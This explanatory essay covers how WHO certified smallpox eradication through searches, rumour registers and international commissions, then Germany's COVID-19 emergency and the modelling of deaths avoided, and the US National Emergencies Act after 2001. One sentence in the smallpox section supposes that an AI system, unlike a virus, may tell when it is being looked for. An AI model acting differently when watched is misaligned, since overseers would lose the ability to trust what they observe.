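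## How smallpox was certified as gone

On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared that smallpox had been eradicated worldwide. Nobody could examine every person on earth for the disease, the way engineers before 2000 could check a computer program for the date fault. Over the next four years, the countries that still vaccinated routinely against smallpox stopped.

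The officials who prepared the declaration had learned that a country without reported cases might simply have poor reporting, so they did not trust a quiet period. In 1971 neither the Indian government nor WHO knew of a serious outbreak in a refugee camp in West Bengal until an American epidemiologist noticed smallpox patients in a television news film shot there. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a history by leaders of the campaign, describes this episode in its chapter *The Certification of Eradication*, under the heading "The Absence of Evidence is not Evidence of Absence". WHO's staff therefore wanted surveillance so good that a surviving outbreak would almost certainly be reported.

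### Why smallpox could not hide for long

Variola virus, which causes smallpox, spreads directly from person to person and nearly always causes a rash, which villagers could recognise from a picture. Infections without symptoms were rare and did not lead to further cases. The virus did not lie dormant in survivors, and no animal carried it. It could therefore survive in a country only by giving one person after another a rash, so WHO's experts could define eradication as the end of clinical illness, which searchers could look for. The same definition would have been useless for tuberculosis or plague. A virus also cannot tell when somebody is looking for it, which may not be true of an AI system.

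The biology of smallpox also made it easier to tell whether the threat was gone or only suppressed. The virus dies out if it infects nobody, so vaccination could not merely suppress it at zero cases for years. If a country truly had no cases for two years, the virus was no longer circulating there, and people could catch it only from outside the country or from a stored sample.

An animal reservoir would have invalidated this reasoning, as happened with yellow fever. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, another chapter of the history, describes how the Rockefeller Foundation's health commission agreed in 1915 to help eradicate yellow fever worldwide. The commission assumed in its plan that the virus lived only in people and in one species of mosquito found in towns. Doctors in Colombia had already seen patients who caught the disease in the forest. When another outbreak occurred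 in the same district in 1916, without the usual mosquito, the commission's experts decided the diagnosis must be wrong. In the 1930s, researchers found signs of past infection in forest monkeys across Africa and South America, which meant that yellow fever could come back even after disappearing from every city.

Smallpox investigators looked hard for an animal source. Monkeys could catch smallpox, and in one experiment it spread from monkey to monkey for up to six rounds. But smallpox could not persist in an isolated human population of fewer than 200,000, and most monkey populations were probably too small to sustain it either. Epidemiologists investigated thousands of outbreaks in Africa and Asia without tracing one to an animal, though in a few they found no source at all. The most worrying evidence came from laboratories in the Netherlands and Moscow, which reported finding six viruses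 very like variola in monkey cells and in wild animals from Zaire. Virologists were still trying to explain these viruses in the early 1980s, after WHO had declared smallpox eradicated. The chapter concludes that there is no animal reservoir.

### The two-year rule

WHO would certify a country only after at least two years had passed since its last known case. Surveillance during those years also had to be "sufficiently sensitive to have detected a case had it occurred", according to WHO's weekly bulletin of 26 October 1979, reproduced in *The Completion of Global Certification*. The surveillance requirement matters more than the number of years, because a government that has stopped looking can go decades without finding a case.

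The choice of two years was arbitrary. A WHO scientific group adopted it in 1967 without much discussion, but later experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. Two years is about three times the longest delay. WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough where active searching continued, but they kept the two-year rule to be safe.

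Malawi reported its last smallpox case in December 1969, according to *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*. But in April 1972 a WHO epidemiologist, Ziaul Islam, found 48 people in a remote southern area with scars from smallpox they had caught between April 1970 and February 1971. The disease had kept spreading there for up to 14 months after the last reported case, then died out without health workers noticing.

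Fourteen months is still well within two years, but Islam made his discovery 28 months after the last report. Officials who had simply counted two years from that report could have certified Malawi before anyone knew about the later cases. The disease had gone by then, but they would have been wrong to think that their surveillance would have caught it. The certifiers did not visit Malawi until March 1978, when even three doubtful cases that villagers dated to September 1972 were more than five years old.

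A long wait can make up for weak surveillance, because smallpox had to keep infecting people to survive. If a health service has an independent 2% chance of detecting each case, it has a 98% chance of detecting at least one in 200. Smallpox would have needed many hundreds of cases to survive for several years.

Western Africa was certified free of smallpox in 1976, six years after its last case in May 1970, although surveillance had largely declined after 1972. The region's health services were weak, but they had noticed other rare and serious diseases, such as Lassa fever, within months. WHO relied on this record, which was good evidence that they would have noticed smallpox if it had continued for those six years.

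### How the searchers looked

National health workers did most of the searching, often with help from WHO staff. They began with active searches, going from house to house or asking at schools, markets and watering places, and showing people a picture of a smallpox patient. India had its last case in May 1975 and completed three national searches by the end of 1976. Each covered more than 600,000 villages, at least 98% of the total, according to *Certification by International Commissions*. The last search employed 152,441 people, including about 8,000 assessors who rechecked the work. Assessors found that searchers had visited 94% to 97% of the villages checked. Bangladesh ran eight national searches in two years, each with 50,000 to 60,000 workers.

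None of these searches found smallpox, but India's searchers found 379,297 cases of chickenpox in the spring of 1976 alone. Chickenpox also causes a fever and a rash, so these cases were a sign that the searchers were looking properly and that families were reporting sick people.

Survey teams also looked for old scars. Variola major, the severe form of smallpox, left permanent pockmarks on the faces of about 70% of its survivors in Asia. The teams concentrated on children, whose illnesses were more likely to be recent, and asked when each scarred child had been ill. In Bangladesh they examined 465,892 people under 20 and found 417 who had caught smallpox in 1972, 329 in 1973, 139 in 1974, 54 in 1975 and none in 1976. The old scars also served as a check on the teams, because a team that missed them would probably miss new ones too.

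Pockmark surveys were better at ruling out large epidemics than small outbreaks. Bangladesh reported 13,798 cases in 1975, so the survey found about one scarred person for every 256 reported cases. At that rate, it would have missed an outbreak of 100 cases about two-thirds of the time and an outbreak of 1,000 cases about 2% of the time.

Surveys for facial scars were of little use in Brazil, Ethiopia and Somalia, where the last cases were variola minor, a milder form of smallpox. In Somalia, only 7% of patients had clear facial scars a year after recovery. Health workers in such places collected reports of chickenpox instead, because doctors sometimes confused it with mild smallpox. A system that picked up many chickenpox cases would probably have picked up smallpox too, and laboratory tests could reveal a wrong diagnosis.

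In 1974 India introduced rumour registers, in which health offices recorded suspected smallpox and later every fever with a rash. Qualified staff had to investigate each entry. Health offices made 1,951,487 entries in 1976, and none proved to be smallpox. WHO set up an international register in Geneva in 1978.

When a diagnosis was in doubt, health workers sent scabs or fluid from the rash to a laboratory. WHO's collaborating laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested 288 specimens in 1974 and more than 4,200 in each of 1978 and 1979. Their last positive result was in October 1977, the same month that the last natural case occurred in Somalia. Over the next two years they tested 6,671 specimens from Somalia and its neighbours, and all were negative.

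The laboratories found smallpox particles in a very high share of specimens from real cases. In several countries they could see the chickenpox virus in only about a quarter to a third of the specimens from chickenpox patients, but this doesn't necessarily mean they would miss smallpox as well. Chickenpox particles are fragile and often broke up on the journey, while smallpox particles are much tougher.

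Publicity and rewards encouraged people to report suspected cases. The idea of a reward came from Indonesia, where local officials had hidden cases because they feared punishment. In parts of India, superiors took a reported case as a sign that the local health officer had vaccinated badly, and might transfer him. A reward gave his junior staff a reason to report the case without going through him. India had raised its reward from 10 to 100 rupees by the end of 1974, and it offered 1,000 rupees, about $100, from July 1975, after its last case. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person anywhere to report a confirmed case of person-to-person smallpox. False alarms came from as far away as France and the United States, but nobody collected the reward.

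An unclaimed reward for reporting smallpox is weak evidence that the disease is gone if nobody has heard of the reward, so assessors also asked whether people knew about it. In India, about 70% of families knew of the reward and where to report a case. Searchers in several countries put up so many posters that people asked them to stop defacing the buildings.

### What an empty search is worth

The value of a search that finds nothing depends on its detection rate, the share of real cases it would find. For a whole country, the relevant figure is the chance that the search would find the disease if it were still there.

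Suppose there is a 50% chance that smallpox persists, and three independent searches find nothing. If each search had an 80% chance of finding the disease, all three would miss it with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the disease persists is now

(0.5 × 0.008) ÷ (0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If each search had only a 10% chance of finding the disease, the chance of all three missing it would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, and the probability that it persists would still be 42%. In both cases the government could truthfully announce that three national searches had found no smallpox. It would need 46 of the weaker searches to get as much assurance as the three good ones give.

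Good searches are also much more informative than quiet years under an emergency body. If the body prevented 95% of disasters, as in the earlier example, it would take about 480 quiet years to lower the probability of a real threat to 0.8%.

In Burma, a huge search had almost no power to detect anything. In 1977 national teams examined 1.97 million children aged 5 to 14 and reported no pockmarks. An international commission then examined about 58,000 people and found 399 with pockmarks, 14 of them under 14. Even if such scars were only a tenth as common among the children in the national survey, the teams should have found dozens. They may have misunderstood what counted as a pockmark. The commission still certified Burma, because its own survey and questioning found no sign of smallpox after 1969, but the national survey had contributed very little.

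As with the ten unprotected provinces, the calculation is valid only if the searches are independent. If all three avoid the same dangerous district, the second and third provide no new information about it. In the extreme case, each search has an 80% chance of finding the disease if it is present, but all three would miss it in the same circumstances. The probability that the disease persists is then 17% after one empty search and still 17% after three.

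Smallpox could have gone undetected in the Ogaden desert, where Ethiopia borders Somalia. The Somali army overran the area in July 1977 and the Ethiopian smallpox staff had to stop work there, while smallpox was still spreading in southern Somalia. Armed men had already kidnapped one of the programme's helicopter pilots and a WHO epidemiologist. WHO then arranged for local workers to search the area from the Somali side, with the agreement of the guerrillas who controlled it alongside the army. These workers visited 599 villages and 383 watering places and investigated 219 rumours. Many of the rumours were probably exaggerated, because workers who reported possible cases could expect to keep their jobs. This was a less serious problem than leaving a district unsearched, because investigators could check the rumours.

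### The visiting commissions

After the searches, an international commission of outside experts visited the country. Its members could rarely leave their jobs for more than three or four weeks, so they could search only a small part of the population for smallpox. They studied the country's report, chose which villages and clinics to visit, questioned staff and checked records. Then they judged whether the country would have found any case that occurred in the previous two years.

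WHO wanted outsiders to certify that smallpox was gone because its own smallpox staff had an interest in announcing success. Most emergency bodies have the opposite interest, since they lose their powers if the danger ends. In either case, people outside the body should decide whether the danger has ended.

The first commission, which went to South America in 1973, was a poor model. It examined the records superficially, and its chairman was Brazil's secretary of public health, although Brazil was the main country under review. For the Indonesian commission the next year, WHO asked the governments of Australia and Malaysia to nominate members because, as neighbours, their countries would be most at risk from a mistake. One of these members had heard rumours of cases in Sumatra, and the other thought the slums of Jakarta almost certainly had smallpox. WHO's staff welcomed their doubts because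 other countries would be more likely to trust a verdict that had persuaded these two.

Each commission had to conclude either that it was satisfied smallpox had gone, or that it would be satisfied once the country had taken specific further steps and found no new cases. Members with doubts therefore had to say what evidence would resolve them. This is a good rule for any emergency mandate because it prevents reviewers from extending the mandate indefinitely because of a vague worry.

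A Global Commission of scientists reviewed the worldwide results. In December 1978 it refused to certify South Africa because there were no laboratory results from chickenpox patients there. Its members agreed to certify the country the following April, after the first 100 specimens had tested negative for smallpox. The Commission also deferred its decisions on China, Democratic Kampuchea (now Cambodia), Iraq and Madagascar for lack of evidence.

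China was the hardest case, because its government saw no need for outsiders to confirm that smallpox had gone. In July 1979 it finally allowed two experts to visit, and they came away confident that its health system would have detected any outbreak after 1960. But there had been outbreaks between 1962 and 1965, with more than 250 cases, and WHO did not learn of them until the 1980s. They had started with variolation, an old practice of deliberately infecting people with material from smallpox patients to make them immune. The experts had been overconfident, but the certificate was still correct because these outbreaks had ended long before 1979.

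### The malaria standard and the withdrawal test

WHO's older procedure for malaria, set in 1961, required a country to go three consecutive years without evidence of transmission. For the last two of those years, the country also had to go without general measures against the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The standard therefore tested whether malaria would stay away after the country withdrew those measures.

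Malaria needed such a test because mosquito control could stop transmission while some of the conditions for it remained. Three years without reported cases during spraying would not show whether malaria had gone or the spraying was suppressing it. Two such years after spraying stopped were much better evidence, provided that health workers kept looking for cases. WHO's evaluators therefore examined the quality of the surveillance and the plans for continuing it, since without surveillance a lack of reported cases would be almost no evidence that malaria had gone.

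WHO's first definition of smallpox eradication, from 1962, required three years without cases after the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme. From 1967, WHO counted the waiting period from the last known case instead, and most countries where smallpox had been common kept vaccinating until after certification. That was reasonable, because any remaining smallpox would have appeared among the people the vaccinators had missed, including many small children. Stopping vaccination to see whether cases returned would also have been slow, because people stay protected for years after vaccination.

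A withdrawal test may harm people if the danger is still there. It makes most sense when officials would notice the danger's return early and could quickly restore the protection. Smallpox searchers could get their evidence without taking the risk of harm that comes with such a test.

### What ended and what continued

The Global Commission dissolved when the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. It had recommended ending vaccination for everyone except researchers at special risk, because the vaccine could cause serious and occasionally fatal complications. *Post-Eradication Operations* records that 52 of WHO's 156 member states still ran routine vaccination programmes at the end of 1980. By the end of 1983 only Albania and France did, and they stopped in 1984. At the start of 1980, 23 countries still required travellers to carry a smallpox vaccination certificate, but by 1982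 none officially did.

Ending routine smallpox vaccination tested worldwide whether the disease would return without it, though WHO had not needed that test to certify eradication. Each year more people grew up without immunity, and investigators kept following up rumours but found no cases from natural spread.

WHO ended routine vaccination but kept other precautions. Its list of these includes the rumour register, the investigation of suspected cases, supervision of the remaining virus stocks, an emergency reserve of vaccine, and surveillance of monkeypox in West and Central Africa. These precautions were cheap and made few demands on the public. The smallpox unit in Geneva shrank to three doctors, and later two, with a small support staff. By 1985 the reserve held enough vaccine for about 300 million people, and storing and testing it cost $24,000 a year. The precautions could also be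 reduced over time, and in 1986 WHO's advisory committee concluded that the reserve was no longer necessary.

Some armies kept vaccinating for political reasons, and in several countries newly vaccinated recruits infected close contacts with the vaccine virus. By then, vaccination offered very little benefit to offset this risk.

Laboratories gave WHO good reason to keep watching for smallpox. On 28 July 1978, WHO reported in its bulletin that they were the only remaining possible source of infection and that at least 14 still held the virus. In August, ten months after the last natural case, two people caught smallpox in Birmingham, England. Investigators linked the outbreak to experiments with the virus in a university laboratory.

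The Global Commission treated the outbreak like a case brought by a traveller into a country already free of smallpox. Since 1971 the definition of eradication had made an exception for well-defined, contained importations, and WHO had treated a 1973 laboratory outbreak in London the same way, so this was not a new exception made to protect the Commission's claim. That claim was that smallpox no longer survived by spreading from person to person. An outbreak from a laboratory did not contradict it, but one with no link to a laboratory or a traveller would have cast serious doubt on it.

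The Birmingham cases did disprove the broader claim that nobody could catch smallpox any more, so WHO's bulletin of October 1979 was wrong to put the risk at zero. Some experts had wanted eradication to include the destruction of every virus stock, but WHO could not have checked every laboratory freezer in the world. It certified what searchers could check and tried to reduce the number of laboratories with the virus.

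Gathering the known laboratory samples of smallpox virus took several more years. South Africa refused to give up its stock in 1978 and destroyed it only in December 1983. Thomas (2001), in *Variola Virus*, reports that WHO's programme brought all known samples together in two centres, one in Russia and one in the United States. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), no other laboratory may hold copies of more than 20% of the virus's genetic material at any one time. These rules cover only samples people know about and declare. House-to-house searches could not show whether anyone still had a forgotten or secret sample.

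## Germany's COVID-19 emergency and the estimate of deaths avoided

Unlike smallpox, which was gone by the time WHO certified its eradication, COVID-19 was spreading rapidly in Germany when parliament let the national emergency lapse in November 2021, and nobody claimed that the threat was over. The German dispute was mostly about premise 3 of the argument for continuing, the claim that the state's measures had prevented disaster. People had argued about that since the first spring of the pandemic, when a team led from Imperial College London estimated that such measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries.

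### Drosten and the half-empty wards

Christian Drosten directs the Institute of Virology at the Charité hospital in Berlin and helped identify the SARS virus in 2003. In 2020 the German government relied on his advice about the new coronavirus. By late April many intensive care beds were empty, and opponents of the lockdown were holding weekly rallies in Berlin, the latest with about 1,000 people.

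Drosten responded to critics of Germany's measures in The Guardian's interview *Christian Drosten* (2020). CodeBlue's *German Coronavirus Expert Moots Targeted Testing* (2020) quotes him explaining that beds were empty because Germany had started testing early and widely and had brought the reproduction number below 1. An epidemic shrinks when this number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1. "Now, what I call the 'prevention paradox' has set in," he said, because people were claiming that Germany had overreacted. He meant the popular sense of the phrase, not Rose's. He was already receiving death threats, and by the end of May he had become a hate figure for the anti-lockdown movement, according to Colborne's *German virus 'guru' in crosshairs of lockdown critics* (2020).

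Drosten had good evidence of the danger even though Germany's hospitals were quiet. Italy had already shown how fast the virus could spread, and there was good reason to think it would return if people went back to their old habits. The Imperial team estimated that only 0.85% of Germans had caught it by 4 May 2020, so almost everyone could still catch it. Even at the end of 2020 the figure was about 2.1%, according to population studies that Lars Schaade, the head of Germany's public health agency, cited in a statement to parliament. In the terms used earlier, Germans were holding the threat down. Nearly 100,000 people in Germany had died of COVID-19 by November 2021, most of them after that first spring.

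His case was weaker on which measures had kept the beds empty. In April he mentioned early testing. In September he said that Germany had done nothing better than other countries and "just acted earlier", according to the World Health Summit's *COVID-19 and Global Health* (2020). Neither remark shows whether closing the shops had made any difference. If early testing was the main reason the beds stayed empty, that was even a reason to reopen the shops sooner.

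### An emergency that lapsed during the fourth wave

On 25 March 2020 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, declared an "epidemic situation of national scope". The declaration let the federal health ministry issue regulations on its own, some of which could depart from existing laws. Later amendments also tied the 16 states' restrictions on daily life, such as limits on private meetings, to the declaration. *Evaluation der Rechtsgrundlagen und Maßnahmen der Pandemiepolitik* (2022), a legally required report by an expert committee, calls the declaration legally questionable and says that most legal scholars who have written on the transfer of powers to the ministry consider that transfer unconstitutional.

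The declaration expired after three months unless the Bundestag renewed it. The Bundestag last renewed it on 25 August 2021, according to its *Beschlussempfehlung des Hauptausschusses* (2021), so it was due to end on 25 November. Opponents of the emergency therefore did not need to win a vote to end it.

By November 2021, Germany was recording more than 50,000 new cases a day, according to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper. About two weeks before the first declaration, the country had found just over 1,100 cases in total, though with much less testing. The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, who were negotiating to form a government, nevertheless proposed to let the declaration expire. The Bundestag's account of the 11 November debate, *Folgeregelungen anlässlich der Aufhebung der epidemischen Lage beraten* (2021), describes the situation as dramatically worse.

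The three parties wanted to put the restrictions on a new legal basis. They ruled out another nationwide lockdown and left more of the response to the regions. About 68% of people had been vaccinated, which greatly reduced the risk of severe illness, so a given number of cases was less dangerous than in 2020. But the danger was still growing. BAGFW, which represents Germany's main welfare associations, told the Bundestag that when the declaration ended, the risk of infection would still be high and people would need protection.

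The successor law, published by the federal health ministry, kept many existing protective measures in force until 15 December and let each state's parliament retain wider powers for three months at a time. Bavaria's parliament activated those powers from 24 November, before the national declaration had run out, and backed a rule that no more than five unvaccinated people, from at most two households, could meet.

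The end of the national mandate therefore does not show whether the danger had passed. Because so many restrictions remained under other rules, nobody could have used that December's infections to work out what the old powers had been achieving.

The expert committee later wrote that the date for ending protective measures must come from social and political negotiation. That is true of premise 5, which weighs the risk against the burdens of the mandate. But the people negotiating also need to know how much each measure reduces the risk, which is much harder to find out.

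### How the model reached 3.1 million

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (Nature, June 2020), is the best-known attempt to measure what governments had prevented. Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures other than drugs and vaccines. The researchers worked in six steps.

1. They collected reported COVID-19 deaths in 11 countries with a total population of 375 million. There were 128,928 deaths up to 4 May. They preferred deaths to reported cases because most countries had tested only a small share of the people who were ill.
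2. They took from earlier research the share of infected people who die and the usual time from infection to death. This let them work back from each day's deaths to the infections that had caused them, several weeks earlier.
3. They linked each day's infections to those before it with the equation i_t = R_t × Σ i_s g_(t−s). Here i_t is the number of new infections on day t and R_t is the reproduction number that day. The sum runs over all earlier days s, and g_(t−s) is the share of a person's onward infections that happen t−s days after that person's own infection.
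4. They let R_t change only on days when a government introduced one of five measures: encouraging social distancing, isolating people with symptoms, closing schools, banning public events, or ordering a lockdown. They assumed that a measure had the same proportional effect everywhere, except that the last measure in each country could have an extra effect specific to that country.
5. They fitted the model to the deaths in all 11 countries together. The average reproduction number fell from about 3.8 to 0.66, a drop of 82%. The estimated effect of lockdown alone was a drop of 81%.
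6. They ran the model again with the reproduction number held at its starting level, and subtracted the deaths in the first run from those in the second. The difference was 3.1 million, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

The last step determines most of the estimate's size. The team estimated that 12 to 15 million people had caught the virus, or about one death for every 100 infections. At that rate, the second run's 3.2 million deaths would require about 320 million infections among 375 million people. The estimate of 3.1 million deaths avoided is therefore relative to a Europe in which most people catch the virus by early May and nobody becomes more careful while millions die.

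Flaxman and colleagues called this scenario "illustrative only". They expected that transmission would have fallen somewhat even without government action, which suggests their figure is too high, but they also left out the extra deaths that would have occurred in overwhelmed hospitals, which has the opposite effect.

Voluntary caution could greatly reduce infections because its effect compounds. At a reproduction number of 3.8, one case leads to about 792 new cases in the fifth round of infection. If voluntary caution halved the reproduction number to 1.9, one case would lead to about 25 in that round.

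Another model, by Colombo and colleagues, gave a far smaller estimate of 132,400 lives saved. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper opposing lockdowns, cites this figure. The model allowed for differences in how easily people caught the virus or how many others they met. With such differences, an epidemic can slow early because the most exposed people catch the virus first. This is unlikely to explain much of the fall in Germany, where fewer than one person in 100 had been infected. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 23, which is reason for caution in citing either as a count of lives saved.

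### The effect that the model assumed

The fourth step matters even more for premise 3. If people frightened by the news from Italy began to stay at home in mid-March, whatever their government did, the model did not account for that change separately. Its estimates would therefore include the result in the effect of whichever measure came around the same time.

The model could still have shown that the measures had failed, because the estimated reproduction number would have stayed above 1 after every measure if deaths had kept climbing. The fall in transmission is therefore a real finding, although the model assumed that the measures had caused all of it. Other researchers confirmed the fall with different data. For Germany, the model gave a reproduction number of 0.71, and the Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency that Schaade now heads, estimated 0.76 from reported cases.

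Researchers in Sweden reran the published code and found a second problem. Transmission fell in Sweden even though it was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. According to the model, a ban on public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden, but the same kind of ban cut it by less than 2% in the other ten countries. Such a large difference in the effect of one policy is hard to believe.

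The critics traced the result to the special treatment of each country's last measure. When they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the estimated effect changed too. The choice depended partly on definition, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of the ban on public events. In most of the other countries the last measure was the lockdown, so lockdown may have appeared so effective in the model largely because it came last.

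The critics agreed that the measures as a whole had slowed the virus, but they objected to estimating the effect of each one. Governments had introduced nearly all of them between 2 and 29 March, and people who catch the virus on the same day die at widely different times. If a country closes its schools on a Monday and orders a lockdown on the Friday, researchers can hardly tell from the number of deaths weeks later which of the two worked. Flaxman and colleagues had accepted this for the other four measures but made an exception for lockdown.

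In December 2020, Flaxman and several co-authors returned to the problem in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that government orders could not fully explain the pattern in Sweden, and that unobserved changes in behaviour might distort the estimates. This time they first estimated the reproduction number for each day without giving the model the start dates of any measures, then checked whether the measures, or data on people's movements, could explain how the number changed.

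Lockdown had the largest estimated effect whether or not the model accounted for movement. A model with movement data alone fitted much worse than one with the measures alone. Lockdown reduced transmission by an estimated 18.3% through its effect on movement, with a 90% probability that this reduction was greater than zero.

This is a better test, because the estimated fall in transmission could have failed to match the timing of the lockdowns. It still cannot separate the effect of an order from that of the fear that accompanied it. Movement data do not show whether people washed their hands, kept their distance or stopped visiting their grandparents. The researchers also used the same 11 countries and the same month, when many changes came close together, and they said that a full causal analysis was beyond the scope of their article.

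### Evidence that could have come out otherwise

The effect of a lockdown depends on the alternative it is compared with, according to *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. If people are already staying at home, ordering them to do so may prevent few infections, but it may also do little economic harm. A parliament deciding whether to renew emergency powers needs to know what those powers add to advice, testing and people's own caution.

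Sweden makes such a comparison possible because it did not lock down. *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* compares it with Denmark and Norway, which did. At first, deaths and the number of patients in intensive care followed the same trend in all three countries. Two to three weeks into the lockdowns, both began to fall in Denmark and Norway relative to Sweden. The trends should have stayed the same if the lockdowns had added nothing. A difference that appeared within days would have had to come from something earlier, because patients take weeks to become critically ill or die.

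Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, built a "synthetic Sweden" from data on other countries to estimate what a lockdown would have done in Sweden. They found that a nine-week lockdown in the first half of 2020 would have reduced infections by about 75% and deaths by about 38%. They also found that Swedes had restricted their own movements substantially, though less than they would have under a lockdown. A later study, *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, puts the reduction in deaths by the end of June at 43% to 47% and cites Cho's estimate of a 25% reduction in excess deaths by mid-June.

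By contrast, the figure of 3.1 million implies that the measures prevented about 96% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. The two results are compatible because the 96% compares all the measures with no change in behaviour at all, while the Swedish studies compare a lockdown with milder rules and considerable voluntary caution. The Swedish figures are much more relevant to a decision about renewing the strictest powers. They suggest that a lockdown could still have prevented a quarter to a half of the deaths, which is a large benefit. But they come from one country in one spring, when few people were immune and there was no vaccine, so they are weak evidence about Germany in November 2021.

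Another study compared eight countries that had ordered people to stay at home and closed businesses with Sweden and South Korea, which had done neither. The growth in cases slowed significantly in nine of the ten countries, including Sweden and South Korea, after governments introduced restrictions of any kind. The study then estimated the separate effect of the stricter rules and found no clear, significant benefit in any country.

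Flaxman replied on Gelman's blog that failing to find an effect in noisy data does not show that there is none. Bhatt added that South Korea had tested widely from the start, while in March Britain had tested only suspected cases in hospital, so the two sets of figures did not measure the same thing. They had a point. Like the Burmese search for pockmarks, a study that would probably miss a moderate effect shows little by finding none. The Scandinavian comparison is less affected by differences in testing because the numbers of deaths and intensive care patients depend less on how many people a country tests.

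Schaade pointed out that the flu season ended early in spring 2020 and that other acute respiratory illnesses dropped sharply. Flu spreads in much the same way as COVID-19, and doctors had many earlier seasons to compare it with. If Germans had not reduced their contacts, flu should have continued as usual. Its early end is good evidence that they did, though it doesn't show whether they were obeying orders or protecting themselves.

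Later lockdowns provided a further test because governments imposed them at different times. By January 2021 Flaxman thought their effects were visible "with the naked eye", and he invited readers to look at Ireland's figures and guess which week its lockdown began. This evidence is more persuasive than the evidence from March 2020, when everything happened at once. But governments tend to order lockdowns when infections are high and people are already frightened, so some of the fall in infections would probably have happened anyway.

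Germany also lifted many of its restrictions in 2020. Shops began to reopen in late April, and Business Insider's *Germany's coronavirus lead said the country's restrictions worked so well* (2020) reports that Drosten was worried about the reopening. Infections stayed low all summer, then rose in the autumn to a far higher peak than in spring. Based on the figures, a German could reasonably have agreed with the critics in July and changed their mind by December.

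Neither conclusion would have been safe. Some restrictions remained over the summer, and people spent more time outdoors, where the virus spreads less easily. The autumn wave proved that the threat had persisted, as the low share of infected people had already implied, but it did not show that the shop closures had been containing it in April. For a seasonal disease, a withdrawal test has to run through the winter before a good result is reassuring.

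### The 2022 evaluation

The expert committee first met in October 2021, a year and a half after the declaration. The government and the Bundestag each chose half of its members. One member, Drosten, had advised the government on the measures the committee was judging. He left in April 2022, and the committee's report appeared on 30 June 2022.

The members had no doubt that reducing close contact reduces infections, and they thought it largely undisputed that the first lockdown had been appropriate, given how little people knew at the time. They drew more cautious conclusions about particular measures.

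| Measure | The committee's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Lockdown | Works best early, while few people are infected. The effect weakens as time passes and fewer people cooperate. |
| Contact tracing | Works early in a pandemic. Researchers still need to find out when it is better than telling people with symptoms to stay at home. |
| School closures | The size of the effect is unknown, because schools introduced several measures at once. There is clear evidence of unintended harm. |
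| Masks | Can work, but a badly fitting mask has little or no effect. |
| Entry only for vaccinated, recovered or tested people | Gives strong protection in the first weeks after a booster or recovery, which then fades. The effect is hard to judge once the virus is widespread. |

The committee blamed much of this uncertainty on missing data. Germany had no national plan for studying its measures while they were in force. The public health insurers had offered their records for analysis, apparently without success. One government-funded project on school closures was not due to finish until March 2024. The committee had too few staff and too little time for a full evaluation.

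Its members also explained why nobody could fill the gap afterwards from the number of infections alone. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a measure, so researchers have to construct that comparison and justify it. People who judge by intuition also make a comparison, but without stating or defending it. Drosten's critics did this when they looked at the empty beds and imagined a mild epidemic. So does anyone who cites the estimate of 3.1 million deaths avoided without mentioning that it is measured against a hypothetical Europe in which nobody changed their behaviour.

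When members of the Bundestag voted to renew the declaration, they had little German evidence about which restrictions were worth keeping, though the lack of data does not show that the measures failed. Germany's 16 states could have provided more evidence. For instance, if a few had reopened their schools two weeks before the others, with the same testing everywhere, researchers could have compared the two groups at a modest and reversible risk.

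The committee recommended that lawmakers stop making the restrictions depend on one national declaration. It said each measure should have its own conditions, with stricter conditions for measures that limit people's rights more severely. Parliament could then end school closures, for example, without deciding whether the whole emergency was over.

The authorities knew about the gap in the evidence before the pandemic. In 2001 the Robert Koch Institute warned that nobody knew how well school closures, bans on events or quarantine would work in a pandemic, and called for research before one arrived. Its updated pandemic plan of 2016 still listed many measures whose effects nobody had studied.

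## The United States emergency declared after 11 September 2001

Germany's emergency ended because the Bundestag did not vote to renew it. In the United States, the president can renew a national emergency without a vote in Congress by publishing a short notice each year. Presidents have done so 25 times for the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

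Nobody has carried out another terrorist attack in the United States on anything like the scale of 2001, when hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. In smaller attacks since then, a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, and a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, killing 14. Critics and defenders of the security measures adopted since 2001 disagree about why there has not been another attack on that scale.

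### How the National Emergencies Act works

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying what would happen if the country ended its only known national emergency, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee found that four emergencies were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The other three concerned a banking crisis, a post office strike, and currency and foreign trade. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end the old emergencies and control new ones.

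The act's main rules appear in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title:

1. The president declares an emergency and specifies which laws he will use. Many laws give the president extra powers only during an emergency.
2. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president sends Congress a notice continuing it and publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
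3. Within six months of the declaration, and in every six-month period after that, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency.
4. The president can end the emergency at any time by proclamation. Congress can end it by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

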